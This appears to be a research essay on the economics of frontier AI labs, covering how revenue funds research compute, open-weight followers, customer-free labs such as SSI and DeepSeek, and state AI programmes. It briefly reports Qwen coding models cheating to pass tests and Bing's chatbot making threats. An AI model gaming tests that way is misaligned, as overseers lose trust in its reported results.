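General capability is a poor guide to sales for the same reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 standard tests. The method also estimates each test's difficulty, and a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. xAI's Grok 4 reached 2.51, well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 2.26. Yet Anthropic's sales multiplied, and in 2026 xAI rented it an entire data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Businesses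 turned out to pay most for programming, and several Claude models did better on a programming test than their general capability predicted, though worse on a test that required understanding images.

### From research money to better models

The revenue loop would be weak if capability depended mostly on free ideas. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The largest models may have used more, since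 he said only "most".

Such a run is cheap for Anthropic. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, that would cost $100–210 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of what Anthropic seems to have spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. The disclosure therefore rules out a simple version of the loop in which revenue mainly pays for ever larger final training runs, but revenue could still speed up progress by paying for the experiments behind the better algorithms.

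Ho and colleagues had already found a large role for algorithms. They assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and measured the slope in three families of Llama models from Meta, each trained with a single recipe. They attributed any further improvement to better methods or data. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have occurred with training compute held constant. The compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to fiftyfold, mainly because the three families gave different slopes.

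Much of this progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published designs and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result twelvefold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ at frontier scales such as 10²⁶, which is ten million times larger. Good data is also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

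Some methods also become valuable only at a large scale. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of an apparent gain from new ideas can therefore come from using more compute on an old one. Davidson replies that companies probably compare each model with one from a few months before, when training runs were not much smaller. In a hypothetical example, holding compute constant reduces the measured yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone would not explain.

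Researchers need chips to test which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling compute alone makes progress 37 per cent faster. A fivefold rise, roughly what Anthropic's accounts imply for the year to mid-2026, would make it about twice as fast. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Tadepalli calculates that this share falls below half once the growth of research compute is included.

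The exponents in that formula are assumptions, but the reasoning behind it fits how laboratories spend their money. They put about nine-tenths of their research compute into work other than final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if good ideas came without that compute. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gain for the whole industry. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling all research compute would add 0.11 units of capability in a year to the 0.3 that Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods and data. Doubling the compute for final training runs as well would add another 0.12. The combined gain of 0.23 units is about five months of progress at the usual pace.

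OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales grew about fourfold in 2025. If better models caused all of that growth, 0.23 units would raise sales by about 77 per cent, giving a gain of 0.82 and a multiplier of 5.6. If diffusion caused half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, sales would rise by 33 per cent, giving a gain of 0.41 and a multiplier of 1.7.

Both estimates assume that budgets follow sales one for one. A shortage of chips would lower the estimates, and eager investors could raise either above one. They also count only the first year, although faster research would keep adding to capability after that. Under these assumptions, the loop probably explains between two-fifths and four-fifths of the growth in research compute, but the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' slope alone could move the share outside that range.

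### Rivals, ideas and followers

The loop has a higher gain for a single laboratory than for the industry, because a better model also takes customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total sales. If every laboratory doubles its research, none takes customers from the others, but any laboratory that had not kept up would have lost some. Competition can therefore keep research budgets growing even where the extra research brings the industry little extra revenue. Alphabet and Meta do not need a revenue loop to compete, because they spend advertising profits on AI, partly to protect their older businesses.

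Competition also makes individual jumps in capability easy to misread. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible explanations for Anthropic's sudden progress in 2026, including chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, and that the company had been behind on Epoch AI's capability index and may have caught up. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Scaling up that much brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and a company cannot do it every few months.

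New ideas can also speed up progress without revenue rising first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found almost the same change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, though their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. Sales from coding agents surged more than a year and a half later, so they cannot have caused the change.

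OpenAI developed the first reasoning model while spending billions of dollars of investors' money on research compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that companies with a great deal of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, also produced the modern language model and the scaling laws that relate training compute to performance. Others might have found these ideas later with less money, but there is no way to know how much later, and so no way to measure how much the loop sped up their arrival.

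Once an idea is known to work, others can copy it with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer could match the leader's model seven to ten months later with a tenth of the training compute.

The best followers are faster than that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months in September, when the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader. Followers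 can shorten the lag by training on a leading model's answers, which Epoch AI thinks may cut the compute they need several-fold. Models trained this way may also do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than test scores suggest.

Such followers could weaken the revenue loop by holding down prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They report that investors fear models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for laboratories' margins. This had not happened by mid-2026. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85 per cent, even though open models had been only months behind for some time. Customers evidently pay a good deal for the newest model, or for reliability and service that do not come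 with a downloaded one.

The premium does not last, however. The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A laboratory that stopped improving its model would soon have to cut its price or lose customers. Competition from followers therefore reduces the profit from each model and increases the pressure to spend that profit on the next one.

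The leaders' spending may still be necessary, even though the lag behind them is short. Kimi's developers could reach early September's frontier by December partly because other companies had already paid to find out what worked. If those companies' research budgets stopped growing, the lag might shrink further while progress at the frontier slowed.

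## What serving customers costs, and what a lab gains by having none

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show roughly how much a laboratory might save by having no customers. Everything outside research, from answering requests to marketing, cost the company $7.3 billion, slightly more than its research compute. With the same income and no customers, it could have doubled that compute and still had $800 million for administration. Anthropic could not do this, because its income came from customers, but a programme funded by taxes or a patron could.

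### Chips and people

Inference took about a quarter of the compute at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in early 2026. Those are averages, and a popular launch can take much more at short notice. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" (graphics processors). Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan had to wait until it added tens of thousands more. A month later, so many people used ChatGPT's new image generator that OpenAI had to limit its use. Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting", and later said that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research to keep up. Some researchers presumably had to wait for chips as a result.

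A lab can use some of its serving chips for research and training at night, when customer demand falls. DeepSeek said in March 2025 that it did this. A company with customers in every time zone gains less from it.

Staff are harder to move between product work and research. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has never sold anything. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company with a product needs a big staff of engineers and salespeople, and has to devote much of its research to product features. A researcher who spends six months teaching a voice assistant not to interrupt can't use that time to look for a better training method. But some product work also helps research. Researchers run models constantly to generate training data and test ideas, so they benefit when a colleague makes inference cheaper for customers.

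### Release dates and cheap models

Customers also expect new models on time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this pressure affected how OpenAI trained GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning models then let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, these methods cut a model's pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

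OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and might have got something better than GPT-5. But that would have taken many more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a large model, and more training data that takes time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. GPT-5 was probably the first in its series to use less training compute than the model before it.

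This explanation is an outsider's reconstruction, and it includes a shortage of compute for experiments as well as time pressure. A laboratory without customers would have had more time and more free chips. Still, OpenAI may not have lost much. GPT-5 was among the best models in the world when it was released, and hurrying may have kept the company from spending $200 million where $20 million would do. Epoch AI expected larger training runs to resume once the methods had matured.

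A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and taught a small one to imitate it, but the general incentive is strong. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on inference and could offer a better model that costs five times as much to run. Answering the same requests would cost another $8 billion a year, many times what the model cost to train. A laboratory whose only users are its own staff pays mainly for training, so it can choose the better model. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API in July 2025, less than five months after launch, recommending the much cheaper GPT-4.1 instead.

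### What rivals learn from a release

Anyone can study a model once it is on sale. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way. DeepSeek worked out its own training method, but o1 had already shown that such a model was possible, and OpenAI had published a chart showing that o1's performance rose with more reinforcement learning. Rivals can also copy a model's answers directly, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing.

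A laboratory that releases nothing gives its rivals neither proof of what its models can do nor answers to train on, though departing employees and thieves can still carry knowledge out. It can also buy access to everything its rivals sell. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a lead does not last long after a release. Nobody knows how much longer a secret lead would last, because there is no data on leads that were kept secret successfully.

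### Two programmes with $10 billion

A lab without customers makes all these savings, but its budget grows more slowly. Suppose, using invented figures, that two programmes each start with $10 billion a year for compute. The commercial one spends 30 per cent of its compute budget on serving customers, and that budget triples every year. The other has no customers and spends everything on research, but its budget grows by only 20 per cent a year.

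At the start, the programme without customers spends $10 billion a year on research compute and the commercial one spends $7 billion. If both grow smoothly, the rates after *t* years, in billions of dollars, are 10 × 1.2^*t* and 7 × 3^*t*. They are equal when 2.5^*t* = 10/7, which gives *t* = 0.39, or a little under five months. In total spending on research compute since the start, the programme without customers stays ahead for almost nine months. After two years it spends $14.4 billion a year on research compute, and the commercial programme spends $63 billion.

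The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | How long the programme without customers leads in yearly research compute |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months |
| Its budget doubles every year | 10.6 months |
| Customers take 60% of the commercial programme's compute | 1 year |
| The commercial budget grows 50% a year | 1.6 years |
| It starts with $50 billion a year | 2.1 years |
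| The commercial budget grows 30% a year | 4.5 years |
| The commercial budget grows 20% a year or less | permanently |

Doubling the share of compute that goes to customers extends the lead by about seven months. Slowing the commercial programme's growth to 30 per cent extends it by four years, because having no customers saves a fixed proportion of compute, while differences in growth compound.

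Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has been roughly tripling its compute spending each year. No company can keep that up for long, since $10 billion that triples every year becomes $2.4 trillion after five. But a slowdown helps the state programme only if it comes early. If the commercial budget tripled for two years and then grew by 20 per cent a year like the state's, the commercial programme would keep more than four times as much research compute indefinitely. A government that wanted to lead for years would therefore have to start with a much larger budget, raise it almost as fast as the companies do, or hope that investors soon become less willing to fund them.

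Under Tadepalli's formula, the early lead of 43 per cent in research compute makes software progress only 17 per cent faster. That might be enough for a programme within a few months of its goal. But a commercial laboratory that close could also turn customers away, as far as its contracts allowed, and give their chips to its researchers. After two years, the commercial programme in the example would have $90 billion a year to use in this way.

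### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is the purest example of a laboratory without customers. When Sutskever founded it in June 2024, he said that its "first product will be the safe superintelligence" and that it would do nothing else until then, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The company would therefore be insulated from outside pressures. Investors valued it at $32 billion despite its lack of sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

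In the interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, had more compute for research relative to its rivals than people assumed. He said other companies had raised far more but had earmarked much of it for inference and also spent money on product staff and features, so the difference in what was left for research was "a lot smaller". Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI's total funding.

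The figures support Patel's view. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years, it had $1 billion a year for everything. OpenAI spent nearly seven times that on compute alone in 2024, or five times that excluding inference. For 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute at about $9 billion, or nine times SSI's yearly budget.

Sutskever's better argument was about how companies use their research compute. The large laboratories divide it among many projects and kinds of media, while testing a new idea may take little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. If OpenAI divided its $9 billion equally among nine lines of research, SSI could match its spending on one of them. Patel answered that the transformer became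 famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever accepted this account of the transformer but thought SSI had enough compute to prove that its own approach was right. Outsiders cannot check this because SSI has not described its approach.

Ilya Sutskever had become less sure about building in isolation. He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies to make difficult trade-offs. But when Dwarkesh Patel asked whether his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". He thought the work might take too long, and he had come to put more weight on releasing AI step by step, because people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it. Even if SSI took the direct route, he expected a gradual release at the end.

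Sutskever's idea of superintelligence also makes it hard for SSI to do without users forever. He compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system would need to practise in the outside world, so SSI would be postponing the data loop more than avoiding it.

In July 2026, when SSI was still not selling anything, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in the laboratory and would give it access to enough of NVIDIA's newest chips to increase the laboratory's compute tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the reported investment at $5 billion. NVIDIA had first seen some of SSI's unpublished research, which it could judge in place of sales figures.

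A tenfold rise is far more than the commercial programme's tripling in the example, but SSI cannot count on another. The money also came from a supplier that will probably get it back through purchases of its chips, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). By late August the company had raised $7 billion in total, or about $140 million for each of its 50 or so employees. (Nvidia's $5 billion and the $3 billion that Sutskever mentioned would make $8 billion, so at least one of the figures is approximate.)

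SSI also faces outside pressure. Globes reports that some of its investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, SSI had released no product and published no research on its technology at the time of the Nvidia deal. One investor said in August that SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch had been reported by early December.

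### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek had customers but for years did not need them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by the time it set up DeepSeek in 2023. In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the company had no plans to raise money soon, and that its problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek sold access to its models so cheaply that it started a price war in China, and it let anyone download their parameters.

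With this arrangement, DeepSeek produced R1 only months after OpenAI's o1. Its chatbot then became popular around the world, which brought the burden of serving customers that DeepSeek had largely avoided. Soon afterwards, in early February 2025, it stopped letting API customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of servers.

By 2026 Liang was raising money from outsiders after all. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led the June funding round himself, which kept him in control, and had repeatedly told investors his goal was still AGI. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. Technology companies supplied 42 per cent of it and state investors 27 per cent. The round was the largest venture investment in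 a Chinese AI company so far and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion).

Even so, $15.8 billion would pay for less than five months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024, when frontier models cost much less, one rich patron could fund an excellent laboratory that followed the leaders. Neither DeepSeek nor SSI has yet shown that a laboratory can lead for long without large sales or somebody else's profits.

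### Staff as customers

A laboratory with no customers still has users, because its staff can use its models. This is called internal deployment, and it often starts long before a release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months it had a better model than any it sold. At the release, the company wrote that it had been using GPT-4 for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation, and to help people judge the output of AI systems.

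Internal deployment can replace part of the revenue loop, because a better model does more of the research that produces the next one, without any sales. In Tadepalli's formula, a model that doubled the work researchers got done would make software progress 46 per cent faster, compared with the 17 per cent gained in the example by having no customers.

Commercial laboratories also use their own models for research, so a laboratory without customers gains an advantage from doing so only if it can run more copies, which it may be able to do. When a company is short of chips, a research agent running overnight uses capacity the company could sell, so managers have to weigh next year's model against this month's sales. A state programme would have to choose only among research uses.

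Anthropic's plans depend heavily on internal deployment. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means having models help build their successors. The company also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. A prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what managers expect. But if Mowshowitz is right about the plan, Anthropic and SSI differ less than one would expect from their sales. Both hope that AI will eventually drive the research, and Anthropic has customers paying for its chips in the meantime.

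In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but gave access only to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organizations to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The restriction also suited Anthropic because it was short of computing capacity and Mythos was much larger and more expensive than its predecessor.

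A restricted release keeps most of the savings of having no customers. The developer has fewer requests to answer, and a rival has less chance to collect the answers. The chosen users still try the model on software that the developer's own staff have never seen. Restricting access does not necessarily reduce sales by much, either. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that began that month, while most customers could not buy its best model, Mythos. It might have sold even more with Mythos on general sale, but customers were evidently willing to pay for its second-best model.

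### What staff do not find

Staff are good judges of a model for AI research because they will use it themselves, but they are worse at predicting what everyone else will do. Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine before opening it to a limited public in February 2023. Within days, users had got it to make threats, and it had declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft found that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting to it for entertainment. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is too strong, because a tester could have held an equally long conversation, but people who think they are testing a search engine tend to ask it search questions.

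Staff are also too few to find rare faults quickly. If 5,000 employees each made 200 requests a day, a fault that occurred once in ten million requests would appear about every ten days. Cursor's completion model handles 400 million requests a day, so the same fault would appear there 40 times a day. A laboratory can produce more requests by running thousands of agents, but those agents will mostly do the laboratory's own kind of work on its own computers.

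Patel put a similar point to Sutskever. He said that aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and that he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that SSI would release its system gradually, but this only partly answers the objection. The first system the public used would already be very capable, and it would have faults that users of several weaker systems might have exposed at less risk.

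Outsiders can also be more candid than a lab's own staff about whether a model is any good. Anthropic's staff presumably used Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 before the company released them, but Mowshowitz says people disliked all three. He links the slower growth in Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models did poorly in practice compared with its rivals'. Anthropic could see the result in its revenue within a few months. SSI has only its own tests and the opinions of the few outsiders who have seen its research.

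## What a state could use in place of customers

Customers give a company money, feedback on its product and a reason to work quickly. A state laboratory without customers would find it as hard as SSI does to learn how good its models are, but it would have far more money than SSI and a government that could use the models. Governments have run large technical programmes without customers before, and those programmes give some idea of how well a state can replace what customers provide.

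### Paying for it

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Both it and the Apollo Moon landing programme were cheap by the standards of AI in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts their total costs at $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 prices. Each took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in its peak year.

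US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so the same share would be about $128 billion a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. Some of that goes on warehouses and on data centres abroad. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a much narrower count, which covers only investment inside the United States and treats spending on computers as AI-related only where it exceeds the pre-boom trend.

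| Spending | Share of US GDP | Multiple of the Manhattan or Apollo peak |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | 1 |
| AI-related investment inside the US, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.3% | 5.7 |
| AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | about 3% | about 7.5 |

The last row uses a figure from Epoch AI, which expected the worldwide total to approach $1 trillion a year. Prices have risen by about half since 2008, so the whole Manhattan Project would cost about $33 billion today. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would spend $33 billion in two weeks.

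A state programme would not have to match the whole industry's spending. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a government with a Manhattan Project-sized budget of $128 billion could spend about two and a half times as much. But if OpenAI's spending triples again, it will reach $150 billion in 2027 and exceed the state's budget.

State funding has not grown like that for long. The Congressional Research Service found that money for Manhattan, Apollo and the energy research of the 1970s rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. By contrast, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The four companies added roughly $90 billion to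 their 2026 plans between January and October without needing a vote in any legislature.

In principle, a treasury could do the same. Matching the four companies would take about a tenth of US federal spending, and in the Second World War the country spent more than a third of its output on defence. Private money is also limited. Over the year to September, the four companies had $62 billion left after paying for their investments, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. If lenders lost confidence in them, a government could catch up just by keeping its budget steady.

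### Epoch's estimate of a national project

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how large a training run such a project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' chips and have ample political support. Their lower budget was $122 billion a year, based on the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Their upper budget was $244 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP, which they give as the peak for all of NASA and is a larger share than Apollo alone ever took.

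With the upper budget, the calculation runs as follows:

- The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 per cent of it buys hardware.
- A dollar of hardware provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year, and 30 per cent more in each later year.
- The chips train one model for 100 days and do useful work 40 per cent of the time.
- Lower-precision arithmetic doubles their speed.

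This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, and the lower budget would give half as many. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by adding up the AI chips already in the United States and those that Nvidia was on course to sell there. These were equivalent to 27 million H100s and would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought a government could find the power by giving the project priority over other users.

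Private spending has since overtaken the estimate. A project spending $244 billion a year would now spend a third as much as the four companies. About 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, under one of Epoch AI's assumptions about installation times, and the stock of chips sold had tripled in a year. If the number operating tripled in 2026, it would reach 48 million. The United States would then need to host only 56 per cent of them to reach its 27 million chips a year ahead of schedule, without a national project.

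The state could still add something by pooling developers' chips. OpenAI used 10–15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Merging all five would give the new laboratory at most three to five times what OpenAI had. Berg and Ho estimate the gain from pooling at four to five times, worth about a year of progress. A government can do this only once, and many of the pooled chips would be serving customers until it cut those customers off.

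A state may also be wrong to spend its money on one enormous training run. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a two-thousandth of the compute in Epoch's headline figure, and laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. Berg and Ho concede that spending more money can't easily speed up experiments and trial runs.

They also point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt the project and cut off Nvidia's supplies at the same time. The risk is considerable, since most of what American companies spend on data centres goes on imports, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. The Manhattan Project was less exposed to this kind of risk because it built its own factories. Around 80 per cent of its spending went to the two sites producing bomb material and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the centre of the research, according to the Federation of American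 Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

### The soft budget constraint

A company that makes things nobody wants eventually runs out of money. In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai described what happens to organizations that don't face this threat. Socialist governments never closed state firms that lost money, so the firms had what Kornai called a soft budget constraint. According to a summary by the economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), firms demanded ever more materials and barely reacted to prices because losses did not matter, and the whole economy suffered shortages.

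Even a sensible government can end up rescuing a failing project. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) treats this as a problem of commitment. Suppose a state laboratory spends $10 billion on a model that turns out badly, and another $10 billion would rescue it and produce something worth $15 billion. Nobody would have approved the project at the start for $20 billion. But the first $10 billion has gone, so officials now compare the next $10 billion with the $15 billion and pay. A laboratory director who can see this coming has little reason to choose projects carefully or report bad news early.

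Private AI companies don't always face a hard budget constraint either. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) objects to limiting the idea to rescues of loss-making socialist firms. Google's and Meta's advertising profits can cover years of losses on AI. Investors sometimes object. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value the day after its October 2026 results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) links the fall partly to slow growth in Alphabet's search business. The company still kept its spending plan for the year. OpenAI, with no older business to support it, had to accept a smaller funding round that autumn.

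Defenders of state programmes reply that a clear technical goal can replace feedback from the market. A test can show whether a bomb works without any sales figures. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a main difference between the Manhattan and Apollo projects and the less successful energy research that followed the oil crises. Energy research had to serve security, commercial viability and the environment together, and private buyers would decide whether to use the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to back large plants too risky for industry, closed in 1986.

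Managers with a clear goal can tell whether they have succeeded, but the goal does little to control the cost. The Manhattan Project's first estimate was $148 million, and the final bill was $2.2 billion. Part of the money went on pursuing both uranium and plutonium as bomb materials, because nobody knew which would work. A clear goal also doesn't help much before anyone knows how to reach it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a crash programme could greatly shorten the path to AGI only once the theory is good enough to provide a clear roadmap.

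Some uses of AI have goals that can be checked clearly. People can confirm whether a model has found a real security flaw, and software can check a mathematical proof. "Build AGI" is closer to the aims of energy research, because people disagree about what would count as success. Officials could set a list of tests instead, but the Qwen Team's coding models learned to pass tests by cheating, and a director whose next budget depends on the list has a similar incentive.

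Governments can also impose discipline without customers. Soviet engineers tried to build steam engines for aircraft, competing with other teams for state money. Harrison, in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, found that project budgets were often loose once the state had invested in a project, but that officials periodically tightened them. Officials ended the steam programme in 1939, after seven years. That compares reasonably well with private investors, who have sometimes backed failures for as long.

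### American integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented it in 1958 and 1959. When judging research proposals, the government had backed the wrong designs for shrinking electronics, including an Army scheme for stacking tiny modules and an Air Force one called molecular electronics, neither of which became the standard.

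The US government did much better as a buyer. The Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile needed small, light and very reliable computers, and their designers were willing to pay for them. *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), by the economist John Tilton, gives figures for the American market. The government share covers military, space and a few other federal uses.

| Year | Output ($m) | Average price | Government share |
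|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% |

Federal buyers took about four-fifths of the first $140 million of integrated circuits produced. Dividing the value of output by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. The price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling of the total number ever made. Government orders therefore paid for much of the early production experience that made circuits cheap enough for ordinary computers. Those orders kept growing after private buyers arrived, from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968.

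The missile programme created a revenue loop with the state as its first customer. Its goal provided a test, because a guidance computer had to fit in the missile and keep working. But competing companies made the circuits, and they could use what they learned to supply other buyers. In the mid-1960s Fairchild sold some circuits below cost, expecting higher volumes to make them cheaper to produce. The case is good evidence that state purchasing can work, but much weaker evidence that a state laboratory can. It would also be hard to repeat with AI models, because private customers already spend far more on them than any government order is likely to be worth.

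### Soviet computers

Soviet officials long argued that central planning was better suited to innovation than a market. The economist Gertrude Schroeder reports that they expected planning to avoid duplicated work, spread information freely and concentrate resources on the best technology. Computing was a fair test of this claim, because the country had excellent mathematicians and engineers. Its BESM-6 computer, which went into production in 1968, could do about a million operations a second.

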